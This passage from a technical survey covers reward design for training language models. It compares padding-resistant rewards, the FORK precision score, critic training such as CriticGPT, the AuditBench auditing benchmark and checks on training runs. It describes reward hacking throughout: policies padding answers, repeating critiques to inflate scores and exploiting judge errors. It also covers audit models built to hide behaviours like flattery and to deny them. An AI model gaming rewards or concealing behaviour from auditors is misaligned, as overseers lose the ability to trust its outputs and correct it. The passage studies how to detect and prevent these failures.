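| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

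Without the relevance part of the reward, precision and detail both improved, but the answers became less useful. Chen's team read the answers and found that the policy had added true but general statements with little bearing on the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law.

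The paper also warns that a precision reward makes answers shorter, but here the number of supported claims rose even with precision alone. The "+ 1" in the formula, which is there to avoid division by zero, probably contributed, because it gives an answer with one true claim only 0.50 and an answer with 30 true claims 0.97.

Adding the relevance part raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. The effect of the detail part is harder to judge because, at λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the difference between the second and third rows may be chance. At λ = 0.1 the incentive is ten times larger, and the win rate fell below 50 per cent even with the relevance part. No people checked these results, and VeriScore was used for both the training reward and the test score, although it ran on different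 models.

Amatya and colleagues retrained this method and found almost none of the published gains, but they used a tenth of the training steps, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. More usefully, they found that among their model's biographies, those with more irrelevant true claims earned higher rewards, even with the relevance part of the reward switched on. Such claims appeared in 36 per cent of the biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. Filler was therefore common with the other methods too, and this short run does not show that the reward increased it.

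A filter for irrelevant claims could be added, but it would also remove some relevant ones. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims and found that the filter was correct on 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed. The fact checker was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted and 65 per cent of those it rejected. A policy trained on these verdicts would lose points for many true and relevant claims, and might learn to favour well-documented facts over equally true ones that are harder to find online.

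*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler factuality reward, which gives an answer 1 point if evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer with extra true facts therefore earns nothing. But if each claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims earns the point 60 per cent of the time and one with 30 claims only 21 per cent. The method relies on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy to keep answers from becoming too brief.

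*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a length penalty that increases gradually. With a limit of 1,000 words and a margin of 200, for example, an answer would lose nothing up to 800 words, half a point at 900, and a full point at 1,000 or more. This limits total filler, but it has no effect below 800 words, and above that it penalizes useful sentences as much as filler.

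### How FORK scores each sentence against a rubric

A rubric already lists what an answer should contain, so a grader can use it to decide which sentences are needed. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, do this with a reward called FORK. It keeps the usual rubric score as its measure of recall and adds precision in six steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each. It discards greetings, headings and phrases that only link one part to the next.
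2. For each criterion that the answer meets, a judge identifies the sentences responsible. The criterion has one unit of credit, which those sentences share equally.
3. Each sentence's credits are added up across all the criteria.
4. The judge reads the answer with these totals and sets a threshold for it. Sentences below the threshold count as unnecessary. The published prompt also has the judge strike out later sentences that repeat an earlier one.
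5. The judge checks whether each sentence is factually correct. One error makes the whole sentence incorrect.
6. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

The reward is the F-score of the two measures:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a higher β gives recall more influence.

Suppose a rubric on removing a tick has four equally weighted criteria: use fine-tipped tweezers, pull steadily upwards, clean the bite, and see a doctor if a rash or fever follows. A padded answer of ten sentences, all correct, meets all four criteria.

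| Sentences | Content | Credit each | Necessary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tweezers | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | Pulling upwards | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3–4 | Cleaning the bite, stated twice | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5–8 | Seeing a doctor, stated four times | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9–10 | Species of tick | 0 | 0 |

The judge sets the threshold at 0.25, which excludes the sentences on species, and then removes the repeats. Four of the ten sentences remain, so precision is 0.4. Recall is 1.0, and with β = 1 the reward is 2 × 0.4 × 1.0 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

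A shorter answer has five correct sentences. They cover using tweezers, pulling, washing the bite, applying antiseptic and one species of tick, but they don't mention the doctor. Recall is 0.75 because the answer meets three of the four criteria. Precision is 0.8 because four of the five sentences are necessary. The reward is 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 / 1.55, which is about 0.77. A reward for coverage alone would rank the padded answer first, with 1.0 against 0.75.

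Adding a sentence about seeing a doctor would raise the shorter answer's reward to 0.91, while a second sentence about species would lower it to 0.71.

The F1 score is useful here because it is low whenever precision or recall is low. An answer with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 gets an F1 score of 0.33, whereas a plain average would give it 0.60. When Ryu's team trained the policy with the average instead of F1, its precision was two points higher and its recall was six points lower.

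### Results on medical questions

The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues. A 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, graded the answers during training. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained and untrained models' answers to separate questions, without seeing the rubric. The win rates are how often it preferred the trained model's answer.

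| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| Heavier weights on faults | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
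| Pairwise preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

The standard coverage reward produced answers almost four times as long as the untrained model's, and they won only 3.1 per cent of comparisons. OnlineRubrics, the best of the coverage-based alternatives, won 10.6 per cent, and the paper's abstract uses that figure rather than the standard reward's as the starting point for FORK's improvement. OnlineRubrics adds new criteria at every training step by comparing the policy's current answers with the untrained model's.

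In one published example, the policy trained for coverage answered a question about coughing, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered the question again several times under new headings. If the lengths are in characters, its average answer was probably close to the 2,000-token limit. This run failed more severely than the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, so FORK's lead over standard coverage might be smaller when the failure is milder.

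The failure of the two general criteria matters because adding such criteria is the easiest remedy. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, and the other required every claim to be correct. Each was a single yes-or-no item in a long rubric, so it carried little weight, and lapses after the first did not lower the score further. FORK instead lowers the reward for each unnecessary sentence.

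Increasing the weights of criteria about faults did little better, presumably because the rubrics contained so few of them.

FORK's coverage was somewhat lower than that of the standard coverage reward, with β = 1 keeping about three quarters of the gain in recall. The paper's claim of similar coverage fits the version with β = 1.25 better. That version reached a recall of 35.8 and a precision of 49.0, with answers less than half as long as those from the standard reward. It also met 42.9 per cent of the criteria about faults, compared with 40.4 per cent before training and 37.2 per cent after training on the standard reward. Raising β to 2 lowered both recall and precision.

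The improvement came from completeness and safety. On a scale of 1 to 7, FORK with β = 1 raised completeness from the untrained model's 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06. Factual correctness barely changed, from 4.90 to 4.81, whereas standard coverage lowered it to 3.77.

The results on science questions were similar but less pronounced. With β = 1.25, FORK won 61.5 per cent of comparisons with a recall of 30.4, and standard coverage won 38.6 per cent with a recall of 31.4.

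### Pairwise preference and the choice of judge prompt

Pairwise preference, the simplest alternative, came close to FORK. The judge saw the rubric with one answer from the policy and one from the untrained model, rated both for coverage, correctness and necessity, and chose the better one. The policy earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Pairwise preference achieved a win rate of 65.4 per cent, 2.6 points below FORK's, a gap that chance could produce with about 1,400 test questions. However, the test suited this method because its training used nearly the same comparison. Its recall was five points lower than FORK's, which is a clearer difference.

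Ryu's team repeated the comparisons with a different judge prompt:

| Reward | Medical, first prompt | Medical, second prompt | HealthBench, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | 65.4% | 80.8% | 89.4% |
| F-score, judge decides necessity directly | 44.0% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| F-score, precision criteria written before training | 20.7% | 88.6% | 80.3% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 68.0% | 84.8% | 88.6% |

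Under the second prompt, pairwise preference was four points behind FORK on the medical questions and slightly ahead on HealthBench. The third row changed most, from 20.7 to 88.6 per cent for the same model. The first prompt, from Mahmoud and colleagues, includes an instruction to mark down long lists with errors, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers left the coverage-based rewards out of the second comparison because those rewards already had low win rates, but the rates might also have risen, given the change in the third row.

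The second row tests whether sharing credit helps. This version uses the same F-score as FORK, but the judge only decides whether each sentence is necessary. Sharing credit raised the win rate from 44 to 68 per cent under the first prompt, but the two versions were equal under the second.

Ryu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, removing the sentences that FORK classified as unnecessary from 40 answers with 723 sentences in all. Recall hardly changed until 40 per cent of the sentences had been removed, whereas it fell steadily when the judge had decided directly which sentences were necessary. This evidence is weaker than it appears because FORK uses the rubric to choose the sentences, and recall measures coverage of the same rubric. The test shows that those sentences were not needed to cover the rubric, but a reader might still have needed them.

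### Necessary to whom?

Judges agree only moderately on which sentences are necessary. Before training, the researchers compared five candidate graders with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 answers. The grader they chose correlated with the majority at 0.53 on necessity, 0.70 on factual correctness and 0.85 on which of two answers was better. None of the five exceeded 0.58 on necessity. Sharing credit reduces reliance on such judgments, but the judge still has to match sentences to criteria and set the threshold. In the tick example, a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.25 would have excluded all four sentences about the doctor, including the first, and lowered precision from 0.4 to 0.3.

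FORK also penalizes useful content that the rubric writer did not think of. A warning not to squeeze the tick's body is good advice, but none of the four criteria covers it. It would earn no credit and would lower the answer's precision as much as a sentence about species. If the rubric has too few criteria, the policy would learn to leave such advice out. Before training, a builder can check for this problem by having a person read the correct sentences that earned no credit in about 50 answers. If many of those sentences are useful, the rubric needs more criteria.

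Partial credit is another possible remedy. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) check each claim in a caption against the video and a list of reference claims. According to Ryu and colleagues, claims that the video supports but the list lacks earn reduced credit, and the reward limits how much they can add to recall. In the tick example, the warning about squeezing could count as half a necessary sentence. The limit is essential because a policy could otherwise keep earning partial credit by adding true but minor details.

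Since FORK counts sentences, a policy might also pad the necessary ones. "Use fine-tipped tweezers, which are available from most pharmacies and come in many attractive colours" is one sentence, and it earns full credit for tweezers. The correctness check limits this only when the added words are false. Ryu's team did not report such behaviour, but a related experiment suggests that larger units leave more room for extra text. In the version where the judge decides necessity directly, splitting answers at line breaks instead of sentences raised the average length from 4,312 to 5,775 and lowered the win rate from 44.0 to 37.8 per cent. Anyone training with FORK should therefore track words per sentence as well as total length.

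All of these policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model stores more facts, so it may need less filler to raise its coverage, but it may also be better at writing filler that a judge rates as necessary. Until someone tests this, a builder with a larger policy could start with pairwise preference, which needs fewer judgments per answer, and use FORK if coverage is too low.

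## Rewarding critics and auditors that report many findings

A grader can lower the reward for each unnecessary sentence, as FORK does. This is harder when the model's job is to find faults, because the user asked for a list of them. If a code reviewer reports eight problems, a grader usually has to check all eight to tell whether the reviewer was thorough or padding the list.

Missing a fault can also cost far more than raising a false alarm. If p is the chance that a reported bug is real, V is what catching it saves and c is the cost of checking the report, then the report is worth making if

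p × V > c

If checking takes half an hour and the bug would take 40 hours to repair after release, the threshold is 0.5/40, or 1.25 per cent, so the developer should want to see even reports that are nearly always wrong. For a bug that would take two hours to repair, the threshold is 25 per cent. A nitpick, a true but trivial complaint, fails this test even when p is 1, because V is smaller than c. A grader that checks only whether findings are true will still reward nitpicks.

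Nobody has a complete list of the true faults, so when a critic reports a bug that isn't on the reference list, the critic may have invented it, or it may be a real bug that the list is missing.

### Planting bugs to create a known target

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) made up for the missing list by planting faults. OpenAI contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and explained each one as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

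The critic they trained, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that read a question and an answer, quoted passages from the answer and commented on each. One published critique shows why this output is hard to score. The code under review was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir", but it checked only that the path began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would have passed. CriticGPT flagged this security hole. It also flagged that the code opened files only for reading and that it printed error details, and the researchers concede that it overstated the severity of these other points. A grader that rejected any critique containing a weak point would have rejected the security warning too.

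The contractors therefore rated each critique on several separate scales from 1 to 7:

- whether it included the planted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one invented problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the others

The raters saw four critiques of the same code together, three from models and one made from the raters' own descriptions of the planted bugs. Their instructions for the overall rating were to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic against it with PPO.

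Planting bugs made the ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had found the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which critique of ordinary poor code was better when there was no reference bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

The drawback was that CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted. Developers who use this method should plant the kinds of error that matter most to users, then test the critic on errors that nobody planted.

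### A bonus for each highlighted passage

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Training CriticGPT to maximize the overall rating instead made its claims more reliable than ChatGPT's, but it could be less comprehensive on bugs that had occurred naturally. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT's caution and partly to the fact that it had less training than ChatGPT.

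To adjust the balance without retraining, they used a search that forces the critic to keep looking for problems:

1. Make the critic start a quotation from the answer, and generate four continuations.
2. Keep the two critiques with the highest reward-model scores.
3. Make the critic start another quotation in each, and generate four continuations of both. Repeat until there have been four rounds in all.
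4. From the 28 critiques generated along the way, choose the one with the highest total:

total = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Suppose the best critiques with two, three, four and five highlights have reward-model scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7. With a modifier of zero, the search picks the critique with three highlights. With a modifier of 0.2, the totals (score plus 0.2 per highlight) are 1.4, 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7, so it picks the one with four. With 0.5, it picks the one with five. An extra highlight raises the total only if it lowers the reward-model score by less than the modifier, so a positive modifier has the opposite effect of a penalty per guess.

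The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. Critiques with more highlights were more comprehensive but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. The paper plots this trade-off but gives no table of values. At the usual setting of four highlights, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors in 63 per cent of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, though the researchers describe the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as still quite high.

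A bonus for length is less risky here than in training, because it affects only the choice among 28 candidates. If the same formula were used as a training reward, the policy might learn to split one bug across several highlights. McAleese and colleagues did not test this.

They also state that the right trade-off is not obvious when critiques help people label training data. To find it, they would have to collect data and train a separate model for every setting, which they consider too expensive, so they assume that catching more bugs leads to better labels. One of their experiments casts some doubt on this assumption. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests, and critiques from an early model did not significantly help them.

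### People who check the list

In another experiment, contractors revised CriticGPT's critiques instead of writing their own from scratch. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often edited them or added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer nitpicks and invented problems, but more than critiques by people working alone. These teams achieved a better combination of coverage and accuracy than any setting of the search. A person can remove a false finding and leave the true ones, whereas changing the modifier makes the whole list longer or shorter.

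The benefit did not extend to overall preference. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those written by unaided people in 60 per cent of comparisons, about the same rate as for critiques by CriticGPT alone.

An experiment with ChatGPT's training data gives a rough estimate of how often a critic's findings are confirmed when a person checks them. The researchers ran the critic on answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these reviews, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of the answers first rated flawless. Some reviewers may have accepted a critique because it sounded convincing, so the true rate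 could be lower than 24 per cent. At 24 per cent, reviewing is worthwhile if correcting a bad rating is worth more than the effort of about four reviews. Starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highest raised the rate and reduced the share of invented problems.

### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

A grader can also compare a critique with one written by a person. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reward models that critique two answers before choosing the better one. Training usually rewards only the choice, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. When the models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 per cent for a specialized 7-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers identified flaws by comparing the critiques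 with human ones, so these figures may include some sound reasons that the human critic didn't mention.

To find a good measure of agreement, Wang's team labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. They then had language models compare the points in each one with those in a human critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparison and all points were counted, recall was 94 per cent accurate at separating correct critiques from incorrect ones, F1 was 86 per cent accurate and precision was 80 per cent accurate.

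Recall had the highest accuracy on these ready-made critiques, but it failed as a training reward. The reward model learned to write too many critical points, which raised its chance of including the human ones. Its training reward increased while its benchmark results got worse. Wang and colleagues do not give figures for the decline.

They switched to F1 and counted only key arguments, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. The reward model earned a bonus if its F1 exceeded 0.5 and its choice was correct. This threshold limits how many arguments the model can make and still earn the bonus, whereas recall set no limit. If the human critique has r key arguments and the model includes all of them among n of its own, F1 is 2r/(n + r), which exceeds 0.5 only when n is less than 3r. The model can therefore make at most two arguments when the human critique has one, and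 at most eight when it has three.

In longer training runs, the model learned to game the F1 reward by repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its critique reward rose implausibly while its choices became less accurate. Repeats should not affect F1 if the grader counts each distinct argument once, so the grader probably miscounted them. The team also trained a second model to predict the critique reward for data without human critiques, and that model may also have scored repetitive responses too highly.

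The researchers fixed this by adding a step at the start of the grading prompt, in which the grader checks whether a critique makes the same point several times and, if so, gives it zero for precision, recall and F1. No experiment isolates the effect of this check, but the whole method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6 per cent without the critique reward to 63.4 per cent. (The paper's table gives the second figure as 64.8, which doesn't match the seven scores listed beside it.) A policy trained with the finished reward model won 52 per cent of comparisons with one trained against a choice-only reward model and lost 39 per cent, and its answers were shorter.

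### Ten chances to name a hidden behaviour

Auditors face the same problem when they look for unwanted behaviour in a language model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to compare auditing tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model and then submits predictions about its hidden behaviour. A classifier is given the true behaviour and all the predictions together, and returns 1 if any prediction strongly implies that behaviour and 0 otherwise.

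The agent may submit up to ten predictions, and there is no penalty for wrong ones. Its instructions encourage it to finish close to the limit if the evidence supports that many, and not to delete a weaker candidate merely because another looks stronger. This is therefore an any-match rule with a cap of ten. It excludes vague predictions such as "the model is biased". Exploring more candidates also uses more of the agent's 25,000-token budget.

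With ordinary chat tools, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which generates varied text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. An agent that knew the published list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 10/14 of the time, or 71 per cent, without questioning the audited model. If it were allowed only one prediction, it would succeed 7 per cent of the time. This knowledge could inflate the scores of newer agents whose training data include the paper, and of any auditor trained on these 56 models.

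AuditBench also can't measure false accusations, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent knows this.

The ten-prediction rule is easier to defend when it is used to compare tools, which is its main purpose. Agents get the same number of predictions with every tool. The researchers found that agents often had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it, and a list tests whether they can form one at all. Penalizing each unmatched prediction could also penalize true findings, because the original model may have bad habits that nobody implanted. But the rule gives no credit to a tool whose main benefit is helping the agent choose between ten plausible candidates.

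### Asking for one description, or none

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained copies of the original model to imitate how some of AuditBench's secretive models answered ordinary chat requests. The copies picked up the hidden behaviours and admitted them more readily than the secretive models did.

To test whether an auditor could use these admissions, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few of a model's answers to questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" They asked it to describe the model's hidden behaviour, or conclude that there was none, without a list of candidates. A separate judge, given the true behaviour, graded the description. With three randomly chosen answers, the auditor identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78 per cent of the time for the copies and 38 per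 cent for the secretive models.

The auditor had to submit one description of the model instead of ten. These percentages are not comparable with AuditBench's, because identifying the topic is a looser standard than strongly implying the behaviour, and the auditor saw different evidence. A builder should report how many guesses were allowed and how strict the match was. The judge's prompt should also reject a description that names several behaviours, or the auditor could put a list into one answer.

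Limiting an auditor to a single guess doesn't prevent false accusations. As a control, Prasanna and colleagues trained a copy on answers from a model with no hidden behaviour, then checked the copy's answers for confessions to each of the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, the confession rate stayed at or below 1.5 per cent at all 35 points in training. For the other two, seeking an emotional bond with the user and promoting itself, it reached 16.5 per cent. When pressed to name a goal, the copy often made one up. Tests of an auditor should therefore include models with no hidden behaviour and give credit for correctly reporting that nothing is hidden.

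### Letting the cost of a check set the balance

AuditBench's rule measures whether the truth is somewhere on the auditor's list, so it can rank auditors in the opposite order from a single-guess test, which measures whether the auditor knows which item is true.

Suppose two auditors each submit ten guesses. Auditor A's first guess is right 35 per cent of the time, and each of its other nine is right 5 per cent of the time. For auditor B, the figures are 60 per cent and 1 per cent. A's list includes the right answer 80 per cent of the time and B's 69 per cent, so A wins under AuditBench's rule, but B would win if only the first guess counted.

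Which auditor is more useful depends on how much work it takes to check a guess. Suppose finding the true behaviour is worth 1 point, and a person checks the guesses in order until they find it. Working through a list this way takes 5.05 checks on average for A and 4.24 for B. The person can also decide in advance to check only the first guess. The table shows the expected value of the better plan.

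| Cost of one check | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, whole list | 0.69, whole list |
| 0.01 | 0.75, whole list | 0.65, whole list |
| 0.05 | 0.55, whole list | 0.55, first guess only |
| 0.10 | 0.30, whole list | 0.50, first guess only |

A is better when checks take little effort, and B is better once the effort of a check exceeds about a twentieth of the discovery's value. A list is therefore better when someone will test each lead, perhaps with a few well-chosen prompts. If a decision depends directly on the auditor's answer, such as whether to block a model's release, a single verdict is better.

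A builder can run the test before choosing between the designs. If the auditor ranks its guesses and gives a probability for each, including the probability that nothing is hidden, the builder can calculate both scores from the same runs and deduct for the effort of each check afterwards.

During training, a penalty for each check discourages stock lists only if there are enough different behaviours. With 14 equally common behaviours and a penalty of 0.05 points per check, naming ten at random still earns about 0.38 points on average. This strategy stops earning points on average once there are 25 behaviours.

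Several of a code critic's findings can be true at once, unlike those of these auditors. The test p × V > c therefore applies to each finding separately, and c should include the harm done when a reviewer believes an invented bug and breaks working code trying to fix it.

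## Watching a training run and judging the trained model

A good scoring rule makes reward hacking less likely but does not rule it out, so a builder also needs measurements that are not used in training. To get them, the builder usually saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and tests each one on the same few hundred questions, none of which are in the training set.

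### What to record at each checkpoint

| Measurement | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Whether the policy is learning to satisfy the grader | Whether the grader is right |
| A stronger grader's reward for the same answers | Credit that the training grader gave by mistake | Flaws in a rubric that both graders use |
| Length of the final answer | Padding | Short lists of guesses |
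| Number of claims or guesses | Shotgun and many-claim answers | Whether the extra items are right |
| Share of claims that are wrong | Guessing | Filler that is true |
| Comparison with the starting model by judges who don't see the rubric | Loss of quality that the rubric doesn't cover | Errors that these judges also overlook |

The share of claims that are wrong is best read alongside the number of claims. If an answer grows from 10 claims with one error to 30 claims with three, the error rate stays at 10 per cent, but the reader sees three false claims instead of one.

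Measuring length takes almost no compute, so a builder can record it at every checkpoint. Checking claims and comparing answers take many judge calls, but doing this at every fourth checkpoint may be enough. With 300 questions, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues' first experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) compares the first two measurements in the table. It uses the medical and science runs described earlier, with a weak or a strong training judge and a reference panel of three frontier models. At each checkpoint, 25 training steps apart, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, those that the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous checkpoint:

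exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the credit for the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30 per cent. The rate includes only new credits, so it reflects what training has just changed. The researchers regard it as a lower bound because a credit stands if even one panel member accepts it.

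| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate | Final answer length, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39% → 65% | 4.1 times |
| Science | Weak | 63% → 75% | 2.4 times |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

The HealthBench score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text gives 25 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.) With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak judge, and the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and climbed by about 25 points.

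The rate can rise because the policy is finding more ways to earn undeserved credit, or because it is running out of real improvements while the judge makes as many mistakes as before. If the judge wrongly credits 4 points of new weight at every checkpoint, the rate is 40 per cent when real improvements add 6 points and 67 per cent when they add only 2. A builder should therefore record the total weight of wrong credits as well as their share. The paper describes training as producing more wrong credits of the same kinds, so exploitation probably explains at least part of the rise.

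The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared its members and both judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, averaging the F1 scores for passes and failures. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credits counted as exploitation in its runs may have been correct.

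The measurement is expensive. Three frontier models marking 300 answers make 900 gradings per checkpoint, or about 17,000 over a run of 475 steps.

### Three groups of judge error

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 cases in which the training judges wrongly gave credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below use criteria for the question about removing a tick.

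| Group | Error | Share | Example of a wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criteria | One of two required parts is missing | 33% | "Use tweezers" passes for "use tweezers and pull upwards" |
| | Too few items | 3% | Two symptoms pass for three |
| Implied content | The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes | 18% | "Remove it carefully" passes for "grip it close to the skin" |
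| | A required reason or qualification is missing | 17% | "Don't burn it" passes without the reason |
| Loose matching | A related idea passes for the right one | 8% | "Wash your hands" passes for "clean the bite" |
| | The answer only mentions the topic | 21% | "Good technique matters" passes for "pull steadily upwards" |

Inferred claims and topic-only matches together make up 39 per cent of the wrong credits. They let a policy earn points by naming many topics without saying anything definite about them. Requiring the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion before giving credit might help, since it cannot quote a claim that the answer never makes. The paper does not test this.

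A different remedy is needed when the judge gives credit for partly met criteria. The judge prompt already included the rule that an answer must meet every part of a criterion, so repeating it will probably not help. Splitting "use tweezers and pull upwards" into two criteria prevents the judge from giving credit for both parts when an answer meets only one.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges, across subjects and throughout training. A builder can therefore learn which errors to fix by reading wrong credits from an early checkpoint.

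### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measurement that needs no outside judge. It tests whether the policy, given only the question, has come to write as it would if it could read the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy gets 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy, with and without the rubric in the prompt:

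gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it. The gap is −0.25, so a typical token is only 78 per cent as probable without the rubric as with it, because exp(−0.25) is 0.78. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.70 and leaves the average with it unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.10. A gap of zero would mean the policy no longer needed the rubric.

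This works because, when shown the rubric, even an untrained model writes answers that meet it well. The panel gave those answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, while the trained policies in the weak-judge runs never exceeded 0.38 and 0.36 without seeing the rubric. A policy that learns to meet the rubric moves towards those answers, but one that learns to fool the judge probably doesn't.

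Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Since both rise for most of a run, the timing of their peaks is better evidence than the correlation. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward always peaked at or near the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop the weak-judge runs.

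For the weak-judge medical runs, the researchers calculated how much panel reward a builder would lose by using the gap to choose a checkpoint. Across the three policy sizes, the loss was at most 0.13 per cent, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent if the builder chose by training reward. Both losses are small because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak.

The gap cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, although judges who didn't see the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model. Measuring the gap also requires a written rubric, so it cannot be used to monitor training against an ordinary preference reward model.

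### When to stop

A stopping rule should use the stronger grader's reward and the comparison without the rubric, since either can fall while the other rises. One workable version has four steps:

1. Fix the questions, judges and margins before training starts.
2. Stop if the stronger grader's reward is below its best value by more than the margin at two checkpoints in a row.
3. Stop if judges who don't see the rubric prefer the trained model in fewer than 44 per cent of 300 comparisons, counting ties as half.
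4. Return to the best earlier checkpoint and test it on new questions. The highest of 19 scores is partly luck, so the score that led to its selection will be too optimistic.

The second step is slow to detect a gradual decline. If the change in reward has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question, the margin with 300 questions is 1.96 × 0.15/√300, or 0.017. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward fell from 0.379 to 0.360, a drop of 0.019, so the second step would only just have detected it. The self-internalization gap could give an earlier warning.

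### Evolving penalties for preference reward models

Stopping the run preserves the best checkpoint but doesn't fix the reward. Three published methods instead change the reward during training, as new faults appear in the policy's answers.

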